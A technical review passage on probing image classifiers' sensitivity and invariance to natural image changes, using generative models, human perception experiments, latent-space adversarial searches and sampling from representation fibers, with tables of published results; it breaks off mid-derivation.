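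The researcher can correct for unequal steps by dividing the response by the size of the image change, which gives ‖J_f J_G v‖/‖J_G v‖. Equivalently, the researcher can replace the columns of J_G with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same tangent space, then find the singular values of the product of J_f and the new matrix. In the stretched example, this restores A's singular value to 3. In a real generator, the researcher should leave out directions in which the image barely moves, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies any numerical error.

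Ding, Lee and colleagues used this kind of matching in *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (2024), on a neural network fitted to recordings from salamander retinas. They compared unit-length changes in a GAN's tangent space with unit-length changes in a random subspace of the same dimension. Equal dimensions matter when comparing the strongest responses, because a larger subspace offers more chances of finding a strong one. The retina model was more sensitive to the GAN's changes. These changes were also easier to distinguish when measured by Fisher information, which accounts for the neurons' noise. This second result barely changed when the researchers replaced the GAN with a simpler model of natural changes, so the GAN's errors probably don't explain it.

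The pixel change that the retina model could distinguish best also lay mostly within the GAN's tangent space. The classifier gradients above, by contrast, were barely closer to the tangent space than expected by chance. The two studies used different generators and different measures of response, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure the size of a change. Pixel distance is easy to compute, but it gives a lot of weight to changes that cover the whole picture, so slightly dimming a photograph may count as much as removing the cup's handle. Latent distance depends on how the generator arranges its code. In a flow model of faces, *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) found that random pixel changes moved the code further than natural changes of comparable pixel size. Dividing the classifier's response by latent distance instead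 of pixel distance would therefore make the classifier look less sensitive to noise relative to natural changes.

Perceptual distance is meant to match what people notice, but researchers usually compute it with another neural network. If that network is insensitive to the same changes as the subject model, the measured distance will be small, and the subject model's failure to respond will look reasonable. The choice of distance measure can also affect comparisons between networks. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist pixel noise were not consistently more robust when robustness was measured by latent distance, although the smallest latent changes that fooled them were larger in both pixel and perceptual distance.

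### Comparing the response with human judgments

None of these measurements shows whether the network should respond. In the example, A's lack of response to the second coordinate is correct if that coordinate controls the lighting on a cup, but not if it turns the cup into a bowl. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the researcher needs human judgments to determine which one applies.

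Researchers can test a network's predictions on people. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses Fisher information from a given layer of a model to predict which changes to an image should be most and least noticeable, then measures how well people detect them. If people easily see a change that barely affects the model's response, the model's sensitivity differs from theirs. *MAME*, a paper on finding images that people cannot tell apart, points out that such studies usually test only a few directions to keep the experiments feasible. The eigen-distortion method also searches among all pixel changes, so the resulting distortions need not look natural.

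In *Human sensitivity to perturbations constrained by a model of the natural image manifold* (2018), Ingo Fründ and Elee Stalker instead measured human sensitivity to natural changes. Earlier experiments often used edits such as blurring, which reduce an image's quality without changing much of its content, according to York University's account of the study. Fründ and Stalker trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and showed people its images in grayscale at 32 by 32 pixels.

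In the first experiment, seven observers, including the two researchers, saw a target image between two equally perturbed images, one made from the target and the other from a different image. They had up to six seconds to choose the one that matched the target, and most completed 1,300 trials. The perturbations were independent noise on each pixel, "Fourier noise" with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the image, or noise added to the GAN's latent code. Fründ and Stalker adjusted each latent perturbation until it changed the image by a set pixel distance, so they could compare all three kinds at equal distances.

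They then estimated the noise level at which observers chose correctly 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This threshold averaged 8.91 decibels for pixel noise, 6.77 for Fourier noise and 3.47 for latent noise. The latent threshold was significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. On the usual decibel scale, observers tolerated pixel noise with about 1.9 times the amplitude of latent noise. Near the threshold, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points per decibel of latent noise, compared with 2.4 for pixel noise. Fründ and Stalker interpret these results to mean that pixel noise gradually degrades an image, whereas latent noise eventually turns it into an image of something else.

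They also looked for measures that predict which latent-noise trials an observer would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Euclidean distance scored 0.83 in the latent space and 0.82 in pixels, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer either distance. A comparison of how a standard algorithm divided the images into regions also scored 0.82. Differences in brightness, edge density and local orientation scored between 0.67 and 0.70. Latent noise therefore seems to confuse people mainly by disrupting the arrangement of an image's parts.

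In the second experiment, five of the observers watched one-second videos that moved steadily through the latent space. Half of the videos changed direction midway, by 15, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, and the observers had to identify which ones did. They first practiced on 90-degree turns, with feedback. Their average sensitivity (d′, where zero is chance) was 2.23 for 90-degree turns and 0.20 for 15-degree turns. Three of the five performed above chance even at 15 degrees. People can therefore detect the direction of a change along the manifold as well as its size, although five observers are too few to estimate precisely how well.

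These experiments provide a human baseline for sensitivity, but they don't establish which changes a classifier should ignore. The observers only had to match the GAN's images, many of which looked like objects that nobody could name. A person can also notice that a cup has changed and still consider it a cup. To test a classifier's invariances, a researcher would need to ask people to name the object before and after each change, then run the classifier on the same pairs of images.

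## Random and worst-case changes in the latent space

After choosing a generator and a measure of the response, a researcher must decide which latent steps v to try. An average-case probe draws v at random many times and records how often the classifier gets the image wrong. This estimates how much of the natural variation around a photograph does not affect the classifier's decision. A worst-case probe searches for the smallest v that changes the decision. If that step has length r, the decision is invariant to every shorter step in any direction.

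A classifier can give the same output for 99.9% of random changes to the cup and still fail on a small change that a search finds easily. Finding that change shows that a failure exists nearby, but not how common such failures are. Both probes also tend to overstate invariance, because random draws miss rare failures and a search can get stuck and return a longer step than is needed to cause a failure.

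### Noise that preserves the distribution of codes

Buzhinsky and colleagues defined scores for both random and worst-case changes, starting from two baselines that involve no perturbation. They used a separate generator for each class, or one generator that takes the class as an input, so that every generated image comes with a label. The first baseline, latent generation accuracy, is the share of newly generated images that the classifier labels correctly. The second, latent reconstruction accuracy, is the share of real photographs that it labels correctly after the researcher encodes and decodes them. If the baselines don't rise and fall with accuracy on the original photographs, the generator is a poor basis for comparing classifiers.

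For random perturbations, Buzhinsky and colleagues use the rule

z′ = (z + εη)/√(1 + ε²),

where each entry of η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and ε sets the amount of noise. If the entries of z follow that distribution too, z + εη has variance 1 + ε², and the division brings it back to one. The noisy codes are therefore as plausible as the original ones at any noise level. When ε is near zero, z′ is almost the same as z, and when ε is very large, z′ is practically a fresh random code.

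Under this rule, the noisy codes have the same distribution as the original ones, so accuracy averaged over all starting images is the same after the noise as before it. If a classifier is 98% accurate on generated images, noise of any size can turn a right answer into a wrong one for at most 2% of them. The average therefore gives no information beyond ordinary accuracy, and the probe is informative only about individual images. In one example, a classifier mislabeled the reconstruction of a photograph but correctly labeled 82.5% of its noisy versions at ε = 0.5. A classifier trained on noisy pixels correctly labeled 92.0% of that photograph's noisy versions.

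### The smallest latent change that alters the decision

The worst-case search starts from the shrunken code z/√(1 + ε²), which is the center of the noisy codes. It adds a step Δ and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the true class's score minus the highest other score. The classifier's decision changes when this difference becomes negative. The search can then look for a shorter step by restarting from other points with a tighter limit on the length of Δ. Longer steps have lower probability density under the noise rule, so the shortest step that changes the decision is also the most probable one.

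Buzhinsky and colleagues report the average length of the shortest step found and the share of images whose label stays the same under every step the search tries up to a fixed length. They measure length as the root-mean-square change per entry of the code, so a length of 0.1 means the entries change by about a tenth of their usual spread.

The experiments covered three tasks. The first used MNIST digits and a GAN trained with a 64-number code for each digit. The second was to distinguish female from male faces in CelebA, a collection of portrait photographs, and the third was to distinguish bedrooms from church exteriors in LSUN, a collection of scenes. The second and third tasks used autoencoders with 511-number codes and images of 128 by 128 pixels.

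For each task, Buzhinsky and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in five ways: with one pass through the training images, with several passes, with standard augmentation, with visible random noise added to the images, and with both augmentation and noise. The noise-trained networks stood in for robust networks, which take longer to train. The researchers tested one network of each type per task in their 2020 preprint and three in the published version. The table gives the published averages for reconstructed photographs at ε = 0.5. Pixel changes are also root-mean-square values.

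| Task | Training | Accuracy | Smallest pixel change | Smallest latent change | Labels surviving steps up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | One pass | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 0.070 | 22.0% |
| Faces | Several passes | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
| Faces | Augmentation | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 0.090 | 30.4% |
| Faces | Noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| Faces | Both | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 0.082 | 24.2% |
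| Scenes | One pass | 93.9% | 0.0017 | 0.065 | 31.7% |
| Scenes | Several passes | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.098 | 44.4% |
| Scenes | Augmentation | 97.4% | 0.0036 | 0.099 | 41.5% |
| Scenes | Noise | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.103 | 37.6% |
| Scenes | Both | 93.6% | 0.0149 | 0.094 | 32.2% |

On faces, latent robustness follows accuracy closely, with correlations across the five rows of 0.94 for the average latent change and 0.96 for the share of surviving labels. Compared with ordinary training for several passes, training on noise made the smallest pixel change about four times as large but the smallest latent change slightly smaller.

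The results for scenes are less clear. The noise-trained networks were the least accurate, yet the smallest latent change that altered their labels was, on average, larger than for the other networks. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.83 with the share of labels that survive, but only 0.26 with the average smallest change. The two scores can disagree because a few images whose labels are very hard to change raise the average a lot but the share only a little. All of these correlations are rough because each task has only five rows.

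The preprint reported no association, or a negative one, between latent and pixel robustness on faces and scenes. The published version calls the evidence inconclusive because pixel robustness had a small positive correlation with the average latent changes but a negative one with the shares. A safer conclusion is that a large gain in pixel robustness brought little or no gain in latent robustness.

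A smaller test on ImageNet gave similar results. Buzhinsky and colleagues used BigGAN, a large GAN that takes the class as an input, to compare four standard networks with one robust network. The robust network's smallest pixel change was about 14 times that of the next best network, but its smallest latent change was only 5% larger than the next best. It still ranked first on the latent measure despite an accuracy of only 52%, so accuracy doesn't fully explain latent robustness either. Across the five networks, the correlations between accuracy and the latent scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.68.

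The face results also show how much the two probes can differ. At ε = 0.5, random noise has a root-mean-square size of about 0.45, nearly five times the smallest harmful step of 0.095, yet it would rarely change the decision on a typical face. In a 511-number code, a step with a root-mean-square size of 0.095 covers a distance of 0.095 × √511, or about 2.15, but the noise moves the code in any one direction with a standard deviation of only 0.45. If the boundary between the classes were flat, the noise would have to move the code nearly five standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it, which happens less than once in a million draws.

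This geometry may be one reason why latent robustness follows accuracy. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it determines how often random noise crosses it. Averaged over images, accuracy under this noise is the same as reconstruction accuracy, which is close to ordinary accuracy. More accurate classifiers should then have more distant boundaries. Buzhinsky and colleagues call this explanation speculative because they had not confirmed that the relationship holds for a generator combined with a nonlinear classifier.

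The generator also affected the scores. About half of the smallest changes found on faces at ε = 0.5 produced visible artifacts, even though the perturbed codes were more probable than the original ones, so a probable code doesn't guarantee a realistic image. Starting from newly generated faces instead of reconstructed photographs reduced the smallest change for the most accurate networks from 0.095 to 0.067, a larger difference than any between the five types of training. Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that generated faces are of lower quality, which makes the classifier less confident from the start.

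On MNIST, the smallest changes were between 0.30 and 0.35, large enough to push the codes into regions the generator had not learned to handle. The digit results are therefore weak evidence about natural variation.

### On-manifold robustness and generalization

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the link with accuracy should be expected, because on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could occur in the data, so mislabeling it is an ordinary generalization error.

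They tested this partly on a dataset whose manifold they knew, which they made by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts with a differentiable program. The program acts as a perfect generator, with the font, letter and transformation settings as its latent code. They also used handwritten characters (EMNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA). For these, they approximated each class's manifold with a separate VAE-GAN, an autoencoder whose training includes a GAN's discriminator.

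They first checked whether ordinary pixel attacks stay on the manifold of images that the program can make. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest image the program could make with the same font and letter, and almost always got the original image back. The attack had therefore moved nearly perpendicular to the manifold. This confirms that pixel attacks are off-manifold, but about 99.2% of the squared length of random noise is also off-manifold here, so being nearly perpendicular doesn't distinguish the attacks from noise.

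The on-manifold attack encodes an image as z and searches for a step ζ, with no entry larger than 0.3, that maximizes the classifier's training loss on G(z + ζ). These attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were much harder to find than pixel attacks.

Stutz and colleagues then trained five networks of the same kind at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. More training images reduced both the test error and the on-manifold success rate, the share of correctly classified test images that the attack could turn into errors. Test error and on-manifold success rate were closely related for the letters and EMNIST, and less closely for Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were further from real errors. On CelebA, robustness still improved with accuracy, although most of the attacked faces did not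 look realistic. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed with test error, except in robust networks.

These experiments support a strong association, but they don't show that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". Test error measures how many images a classifier gets wrong, whereas on-manifold robustness also depends on where those images lie. Suppose the manifold is a line 100 units long and the classifier is wrong on 1% of it, so its test error is 1% wherever the errors lie. If the errors form a single stretch one unit long, an attack that can move an image by up to half a unit succeeds on about 1% of the correctly classified points. If they form 100 evenly spaced stretches of 0.01 units each, the same attack succeeds on all of them.

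On the faces in the table above, the ordinary networks had 97.6% accuracy but kept the right label against every step up to 0.1 on only 33.8% of the images. Stutz and colleagues varied only the amount of training data when they compared networks, and they note that accuracy and robustness to pixel changes may be related differently for other architectures or training methods. The relationship between accuracy and on-manifold robustness may also differ, because two networks with equal test error could distribute their errors differently.

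### When the search changes the true class

The argument also requires the true class to stay the same during the search. If the attack turns a 5 into a 6, a classifier that labels it "6" is correct. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, an on-manifold adversarial example must be misclassified while its original class y remains the most probable true class.

Their search enforces the condition only indirectly, by using a generator trained on class y alone, which ensures that the image is a plausible member of y. But by Bayes' rule, the definition requires p(x|y)p(y) to be larger than the same product for every other class. A badly written 5 can be plausible as a 5 and even more plausible as a 6. A search for changes of decision is also likely to end up among such ambiguous images, because an accurate classifier changes its decision there.

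The problem remains even when the manifold is known exactly. The letters dataset contains both H and I, rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and an I with serifs looks much like an H when turned on its side. The program records which letter it started from, but that may not be the letter a person would see.

If some of the successful attacks change the true class, attacks would sometimes succeed even against a perfect classifier, and its "errors" would be correct answers. A classifier with excessive invariance could get a better robustness score by still answering "5" after the image had become a 6. The association with test error could still hold, since the ambiguous images would affect all the networks, but the success rate would no longer measure generalization errors.

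The same uncertainty affects the latent distances in the table. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people to label the altered images, and that the gender of a person who doesn't exist is not well defined. A short latent distance may therefore mean that the classifier is fragile, or that the starting face was already ambiguous.

### Perturbing the generator's internal activations

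A latent code often controls mostly global properties, so a search over codes may be unable to change one small detail on its own. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, got around this by also changing the numbers that the generator computes on the way from code to image. If G_i is the generator's i-th layer and a_{i−1} its input, the altered output is

a_i = G_i(a_{i−1}) + σ_i p_i,

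where p_i is the perturbation and σ_i is the usual spread of each number in that layer. Early layers control properties such as the shape and position of objects, while late layers control textures, edges and colors. Restricting the perturbation to certain layers therefore tests invariance at different levels of detail.

Altering the generator's activations gives more freedom than changing the latent code alone, but the altered activations may be unlike any that the generator produced in training, so the image can leave the manifold even when the code is plausible. Adversarial pivotal tuning adds still more freedom by adjusting the generator's weights.

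Dunn and colleagues applied the method to BigGAN images of the ImageNet classes. For each image they chose a wrong label at random, then searched for a perturbation that made the classifier give that label. They limited the total size of the perturbation and relaxed the limit slightly after each step until the search succeeded. The classifier labeled a volcano a "goldfish" after the search darkened the sky, added lava and flattened the slope. It labeled a Pomeranian an "American lobster" after the search changed the dog's fur color and the glints in its eyes and nose.

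To address the labeling problem, a person who did not know the purpose of the experiment judged whether each image showed the intended class, before and after the perturbation. The averages below exclude images that failed either check and images that the classifier mislabeled before the perturbation. Perturbation sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | All layers | First six layers | Middle six layers | Last six layers |
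|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 (Engstrom) | 57.9% | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Robust ResNet50 ("Fast") | 55.5% | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Standard ResNet50 | 76.2% | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The robust networks tolerated much larger changes than the standard ones in the last six layers, but in the first six they gave the wrong label after changes about a third as large. The result for the first six layers is the most direct evidence here that robust networks can be less invariant to high-level changes. Dunn and colleagues suggest that standard networks depend mainly on texture, while robust networks have learned to ignore fine detail and rely on shapes and settings. Some of those high-level features may also be unreliable, such as a background that usually accompanies an object.

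Differences in accuracy could also explain this result. In the first six layers, the four networks rank in the same order as they do by ImageNet accuracy. The robust networks were roughly 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the standard ones, and less accurate networks may be easier to fool with high-level changes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing robust and standard networks of similar accuracy.

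The search also didn't reliably find the smallest perturbation. The perturbations available to a search over all layers include every perturbation of the middle six, so on the same images the true minimum for all layers can't be larger than the one for the middle six. Yet EfficientNet's average was 36 for all layers and 22 for the middle six. The human check may account for some of this, since it removed different images from each average, but the rest would be search error. The threefold difference in the first six layers could partly reflect how easily the search works on each network.

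On MNIST, however, robust training neither improved nor worsened tolerance of high-level changes. The smallest latent change that fooled Buzhinsky and colleagues' robust ImageNet network was slightly larger than for the standard ones, although they searched over BigGAN's code alone and counted any wrong label as a success. Together, the studies show that robustness to pixel changes doesn't reliably extend to high-level changes. Whether it makes a network less tolerant of them probably depends on the task, the network's accuracy and the kind of search.

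### Finding known faults

These experiments don't show whether a search can identify the feature a network relies on, because nobody knows what that feature is for an ordinary network. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) created faulty networks for which they knew the feature. For example, they trained one network on pictures of castles and palaces labeled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They then generated 200 tests for each of eight faulty networks by perturbing the first six layers of BigGAN, and counted how many tests visibly changed the known feature in the expected direction.

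The search often found the fault. The sky changed as expected in 67% of the tests that started from a palace and 73% of those that started from a castle. For a network that used color saturation to tell an alp from a volcano, the figures were 94% and 88%. Other faults were much harder to detect. When the side of a cup's handle determined the label, the handle moved in only 15% and 16% of the tests. Interpreting such a low figure requires knowing how often the handle moves in tests of a network without the fault.

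The generator can also cause a low rate. For a network that associated leaves with oranges and their absence with lemons, 69% of the tests starting from an orange revealed the fault, compared with 11% of those starting from a lemon. Dunn and colleagues think the generator could easily remove the leaves around an orange but was unlikely to draw lemons surrounded by leaves. They also suggest that a network may have learned another feature that happened to match the intended one. A search that never changes a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores it.

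They then checked whether robust training fixes the faults these searches find. They generated tests that fooled EfficientNet-B4, some with pixel attacks and some with activation perturbations, and gave them to the two robust networks. The networks classified 56% and 53% of the pixel-attack tests correctly, close to their normal accuracy on ImageNet, but only 27% and 24% of the activation-perturbation tests.

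Perturbations that changed an image's true class can explain only part of this gap. In the earlier study, people judged that about 80% of the perturbed images kept their original class. If the same share did here, and all of the robust networks' correct answers were on those images, their accuracy on those images would be at most about 34%. The robust networks therefore seem to share many of EfficientNet's weaknesses to high-level changes, but few of its weaknesses to pixel changes.

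### Shifts of gradually increasing strength

The searches above tested convolutional networks that were available by 2021, and each summarized a network's tolerance as the size of the smallest harmful change. A more recent approach, used in the benchmark *CNS-Bench* (2025), applies a chosen nuisance change at gradually increasing strengths with diffusion models. *CNS-Bench* shows that the loss of performance varies with both the type of change and its strength. One classifier might begin to fail when a change is still slight but get little worse afterwards, while another copes well until the change is severe and then fails completely. A test at a single strength would favor one or the other depending on the strength chosen.

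Controlled shifts also have the labeling problem, because a strong change can leave an image that no longer shows the intended object. *CNS-Bench* filters out such images before measuring the classifiers, and reports that its filter is more accurate than earlier ones. The filter doesn't ensure that only the intended property has changed. The benchmark depends on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and biases in CLIP's training data can introduce unrequested changes. For example, if adding snow also made a cup smaller, a classifier could fail because of the cup's size, but the benchmark would attribute the failure to the snow.

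## Sampling images that a network represents identically

The searches so far start with a change to an image and then measure the response. A researcher can also fix the response in advance and look for images that produce it. If x is the photograph of the cup and h = φ(x) is its representation, the task is to draw other natural images from the fiber of h. Rousselot and colleagues write the distribution of these images as

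p(x̃ | h) ∝ p(x̃) if φ(x̃) = h, and 0 otherwise,

where p(x̃) is the distribution of natural images. The researcher can choose p(x̃) freely. It can differ from the data that trained the subject model, and for a safety test it might consist mostly of high-risk cases.

The samples show what h contains and what it leaves out. If every sample has a cup with its handle on the left, but the table and the lighting vary, then h encodes the side of the handle and φ ignores the table and the lighting. A constant property is informative only if it varies among natural images. The cups will all be open at the top whatever h encodes, because nearly all cups are. Variation shows that φ ignores a property only if the samples have representations close to h, which the researcher can check by running φ on them.

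Samples almost never match h exactly, so the researcher has to accept a small fiber loss, and this tolerance affects how often each kind of image appears. Suppose the representation is a single number that changes half as fast around image A as around image B. The band of images within the tolerance is then twice as thick around A, so even with a perfect sampler, the ratio of images like A to images like B would be twice what p(x̃) alone implies. The share of samples with some property therefore depends on φ's sensitivity as well as on how common the property is.

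### Why one reconstruction is not enough

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed photographs from their representations by starting with random noise and adjusting its pixels. They used gradient descent to minimize

‖φ(x̃) − h‖²/‖h‖² + λR(x̃),

where R is a simple substitute for p(x̃). One part of R keeps pixel values within a normal range, and the other penalizes large differences between neighboring pixels.

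They tested a version of AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's representation and the target, divided by the average distance between the representations of different photographs. At the last layer, which has 1,000 numbers, the average error was 8.5%. When they made the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. It is therefore easy to match the target closely, and most of the difficulty is in keeping the image natural. The unnatural reconstructions are closely related to what later researchers call model metamers.

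A single reconstruction also can't show which of its features come from h. If the reconstructed cup stands on the left, h may encode its position, or the starting noise may have put it there. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore ran the search several times for each photograph. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at positions and sizes that differed between runs, so these layers had lost much of that information.

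They also noticed that the deepest reconstructions lacked detail, and concluded that the network keeps only a sketch of each object. But the smoothness penalty could also have removed some of the detail. Samplers with better models of natural images later recovered much more detail from comparable layers.

Training a network to map h directly to an image is faster, but it still gives only one reconstruction. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained such a decoder to minimize the squared pixel error. The output that minimizes this error is the average of all the images that share h. If the cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the average shows two faint cups, and its own representation may be very different from h.

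Such a decoder is still useful for comparing how much information different networks retain. Allakhverdov and colleagues found that images reconstructed from the image encoder SigLIP2 were more faithful than those from its predecessor SigLIP, which has the same architecture but was trained on simpler tasks. But seeing which images a network treats as equivalent requires many samples from the fiber.

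### Separating what the representation leaves out

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, trained a generative model to produce such samples. They first trained an autoencoder to turn a 128×128-pixel image into a code z of 128 numbers that keeps most of the image's content, including details that φ discards. They had to train it only once per dataset and could then use it to study any network or layer.

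For each representation they wanted to study, they trained an invertible network t. It takes z and h and produces a vector r = t(z; h), which is as long as z. Leaving out a constant, the training loss for each image is

½‖t(z; h)‖² − ln|det ∂t/∂z|.

The first term pulls r toward zero, while the second prevents t from mapping all codes to a single point. If training succeeds, r follows a standard normal distribution independent of h, so it contains only the information in z that h lacks. To sample from the fiber, the researcher draws a random r, computes z = t⁻¹(r; h), and decodes z into an image.

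The team applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. Sample variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that most of FaceNet's invariance arises in its deepest layers. The direction of the face varied more at deeper layers, as it should in a network that identifies people from different angles. But glasses remained visible in the average of the samples at every layer.

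In a separate test, Rombach and colleagues edited one attribute of a face at a time and measured how much FaceNet's output changed. Gender and glasses had particularly large effects. The researchers take this as a sign that FaceNet would fail to recognize people who put on glasses, but they did not measure how often glasses cause a wrong identification.

Keeping r separate from h also lets researchers see what an adversarial attack does. The team took r from a photograph of a Siamese cat, combined it with the representation of an attacked copy that ResNet-101 labeled "mountain lion", and decoded the result. The attacked photograph looked almost unchanged, but the decoded images looked more like a mountain lion at deeper layers.

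The main weakness of this method is that the loss does not measure whether a generated image's representation matches h. The loss falls as t makes the real codes more probable, and any remaining error could appear as variation that φ does not ignore. Also, r always has 128 numbers, even when h determines most of z. The network then has to turn a lot of random variation into very small changes in the code, which is difficult to learn precisely.

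### Conditioning a GAN on class scores

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) modified BigGAN to take all 1,000 of an ImageNet classifier's raw class scores, or logits, instead of a class label. The generator produces a 64-by-64-pixel image from these scores, h, and a random vector r of 120 numbers. h determines how much the generator scales and shifts each group of its internal values.

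The discriminator rates a real or generated image x̃ with

D(x̃, h) = (w₁ + W₂h)ᵀΨ(x̃),

where Ψ(x̃) is a list of features that it learns to compute. The part with w₁ measures whether the image looks real, and the part with W₂h measures whether it fits the scores. Keeping h fixed and drawing new values of r gives different images for the same scores.

The generated images preserved much more than the class. Color, texture and background usually matched the original, while the exact positions of objects, the number of objects and left-right orientation often did not. Changing r frequently mirrored a scene but never turned it upside down. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lost left-right orientation and position because their training included mirrored and shifted photographs.

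They compared a standard ResNet-152 with a robust one. Four people looked at pairs of reconstructions, and 76.5% of the time they chose the robust network's as closer to the original. Changing r also altered the image more for the standard network than for the robust one. Both results suggest that robust training makes the scores retain more information about each image, so natural images on a robust network's fiber differ less from each other.

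However, many of the generated images were not on the fiber. When the team fed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back to the classifiers, the label stayed the same only 54% of the time for the robust network and 49.3% for the standard one. Images with identical scores must have identical labels, so the roughly half whose labels changed cannot have been on the fiber. The classifier may therefore respond to some of the variation produced by changing r.

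The samples can also miss invariances that the network has, because a GAN can fool its discriminator without producing every image that fits h. Teterwak and colleagues note that the generator may not show subtle invariances if the discriminator has not learned to detect them. The robust network's samples varied less, which could be partly because its generator made less use of r.

The experiments also show that comparing only the class probabilities would miss part of the robust network's response. Adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changed the contrast and sharpness of the robust network's reconstruction. The network's scores also shifted when the researchers changed the brightness of real photographs.

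### Conditioning a diffusion model on a representation

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. They trained it on ImageNet photographs, using each photograph's representation h to adjust the model's layers. To sample from a fiber, they kept h fixed and started from different random noise each time.

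They used this model to study self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels. Many of these networks learn to give similar outputs for copies of a photograph with different cropping or colors. During training, the network has two parts. The backbone computes a representation, often of 2,048 numbers, and a small network called the projector turns this into the output used to compute the training loss. After training, engineers usually discard the projector and use the backbone.

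Bordes and colleagues tested the common assumption that the backbone's representation is invariant to the alterations used in training. They altered a photograph, computed its new representation, and sampled images with that representation. With the backbones of DINO and SimCLR, two self-supervised networks, the samples reflected changes in the object's size, the background colors, and whether the photograph was in color or grayscale. Vertical shifts made no visible difference. Samples based on the projector's output varied much more and no longer reflected the background colors or whether the photograph was in color, but they still seemed to reflect the object's size.

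So the training produces invariance mostly in the projector, which engineers discard afterward. This fits the ImageNet results, where a simple classifier was about 10 percentage points more accurate with the backbone's representation than with the projector's output.

Kvinge and colleagues found that SimCLR was highly invariant to mirroring, which is compatible with these results. They measured how far the representation moved, whereas a conditional generator can learn to use even a very small difference in h. A property can therefore stay constant across the samples even if it hardly affects distances between representations.

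To check the samples, Bordes and colleagues compared each one's representation with those of 50,000 photographs. For the self-supervised networks, the photograph that supplied h was almost always the closest, with average ranks between 1.00 and 1.16. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65. This network's samples also varied more in background and style, and part of that variation could come from a poorer match to h. The higher rank doesn't prove a poorer match, because training with labels tends to place photographs of the same class close together, so a small error can put several other photographs ahead of the right one. A rank of one means only that no other photograph in the collection is closer to the sample, not that the sample is on the fiber.

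*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) is a more recent method that keeps the spatial layout of the representation. It uses the last layer before pooling, where a ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Pooling averages over the positions and leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers. Neukirch et al. fed the grid into a trainable branch that they added to a pretrained diffusion model, and they left the model's own weights unchanged. Training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for each network.

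With the full grid, the generated images kept the original top label 63% of the time for ResNet-50 and 81% for SwinV2, a vision transformer. With the pooled list, the figures were 22% and 23%. These networks compute the label from the pooled list, so an image that matched the list exactly would always keep its label. The low figures must therefore come from the generator's failure to match h, not from the positions that pooling discards.

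A sample that keeps the original image's top label doesn't necessarily lie on the right fiber. Images that Neukirch and colleagues generated from SwinV2's representations kept ResNet-50's top label 77% of the time, more often than images generated from ResNet-50's own representations. The SwinV2 images looked more like the original photographs, and any good classifier will tend to give the same label to images that resemble the original.

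### Guiding a pretrained diffusion model

All of these generators must be retrained for each representation, and none lets the researcher control how closely the samples match h. Rousselot and colleagues avoid both problems by steering an ordinary pretrained diffusion model with the fiber loss, the squared distance between a sample's representation and h.

The difficulty is that φ expects a clean image, while the diffusion model works on noisy ones until the end. They therefore estimate the clean image at every step. If x_t is a clean image x₀ plus random noise of standard deviation σ_t, Tweedie's formula gives the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t, weighted by their probability:

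x̂₀(x_t) = E[x₀ | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² ∇ ln p(x_t).

The gradient in this formula is the score, which the diffusion model has learned to approximate. For example, suppose an "image" is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. At x_t = 2 the score is −1, so the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1, halfway between the noisy value and the most probable value, 0.

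At each step, the method looks for a correction u_t that brings the representation of this estimate closer to h. Starting from u_t = 0, it takes a few steps of gradient descent, usually four to eight, on

‖φ(x̂₀(x_t + γ_t u_t)) − h‖² + κ_t‖u_t‖² + τ_t‖s(x_t + γ_t u_t) − s(x_t)‖²,

where s is the score and γ_t sets the strength of the guidance. The second term keeps the correction small, and the third discourages corrections that change the score. The method then applies the correction and removes some noise in the usual way:

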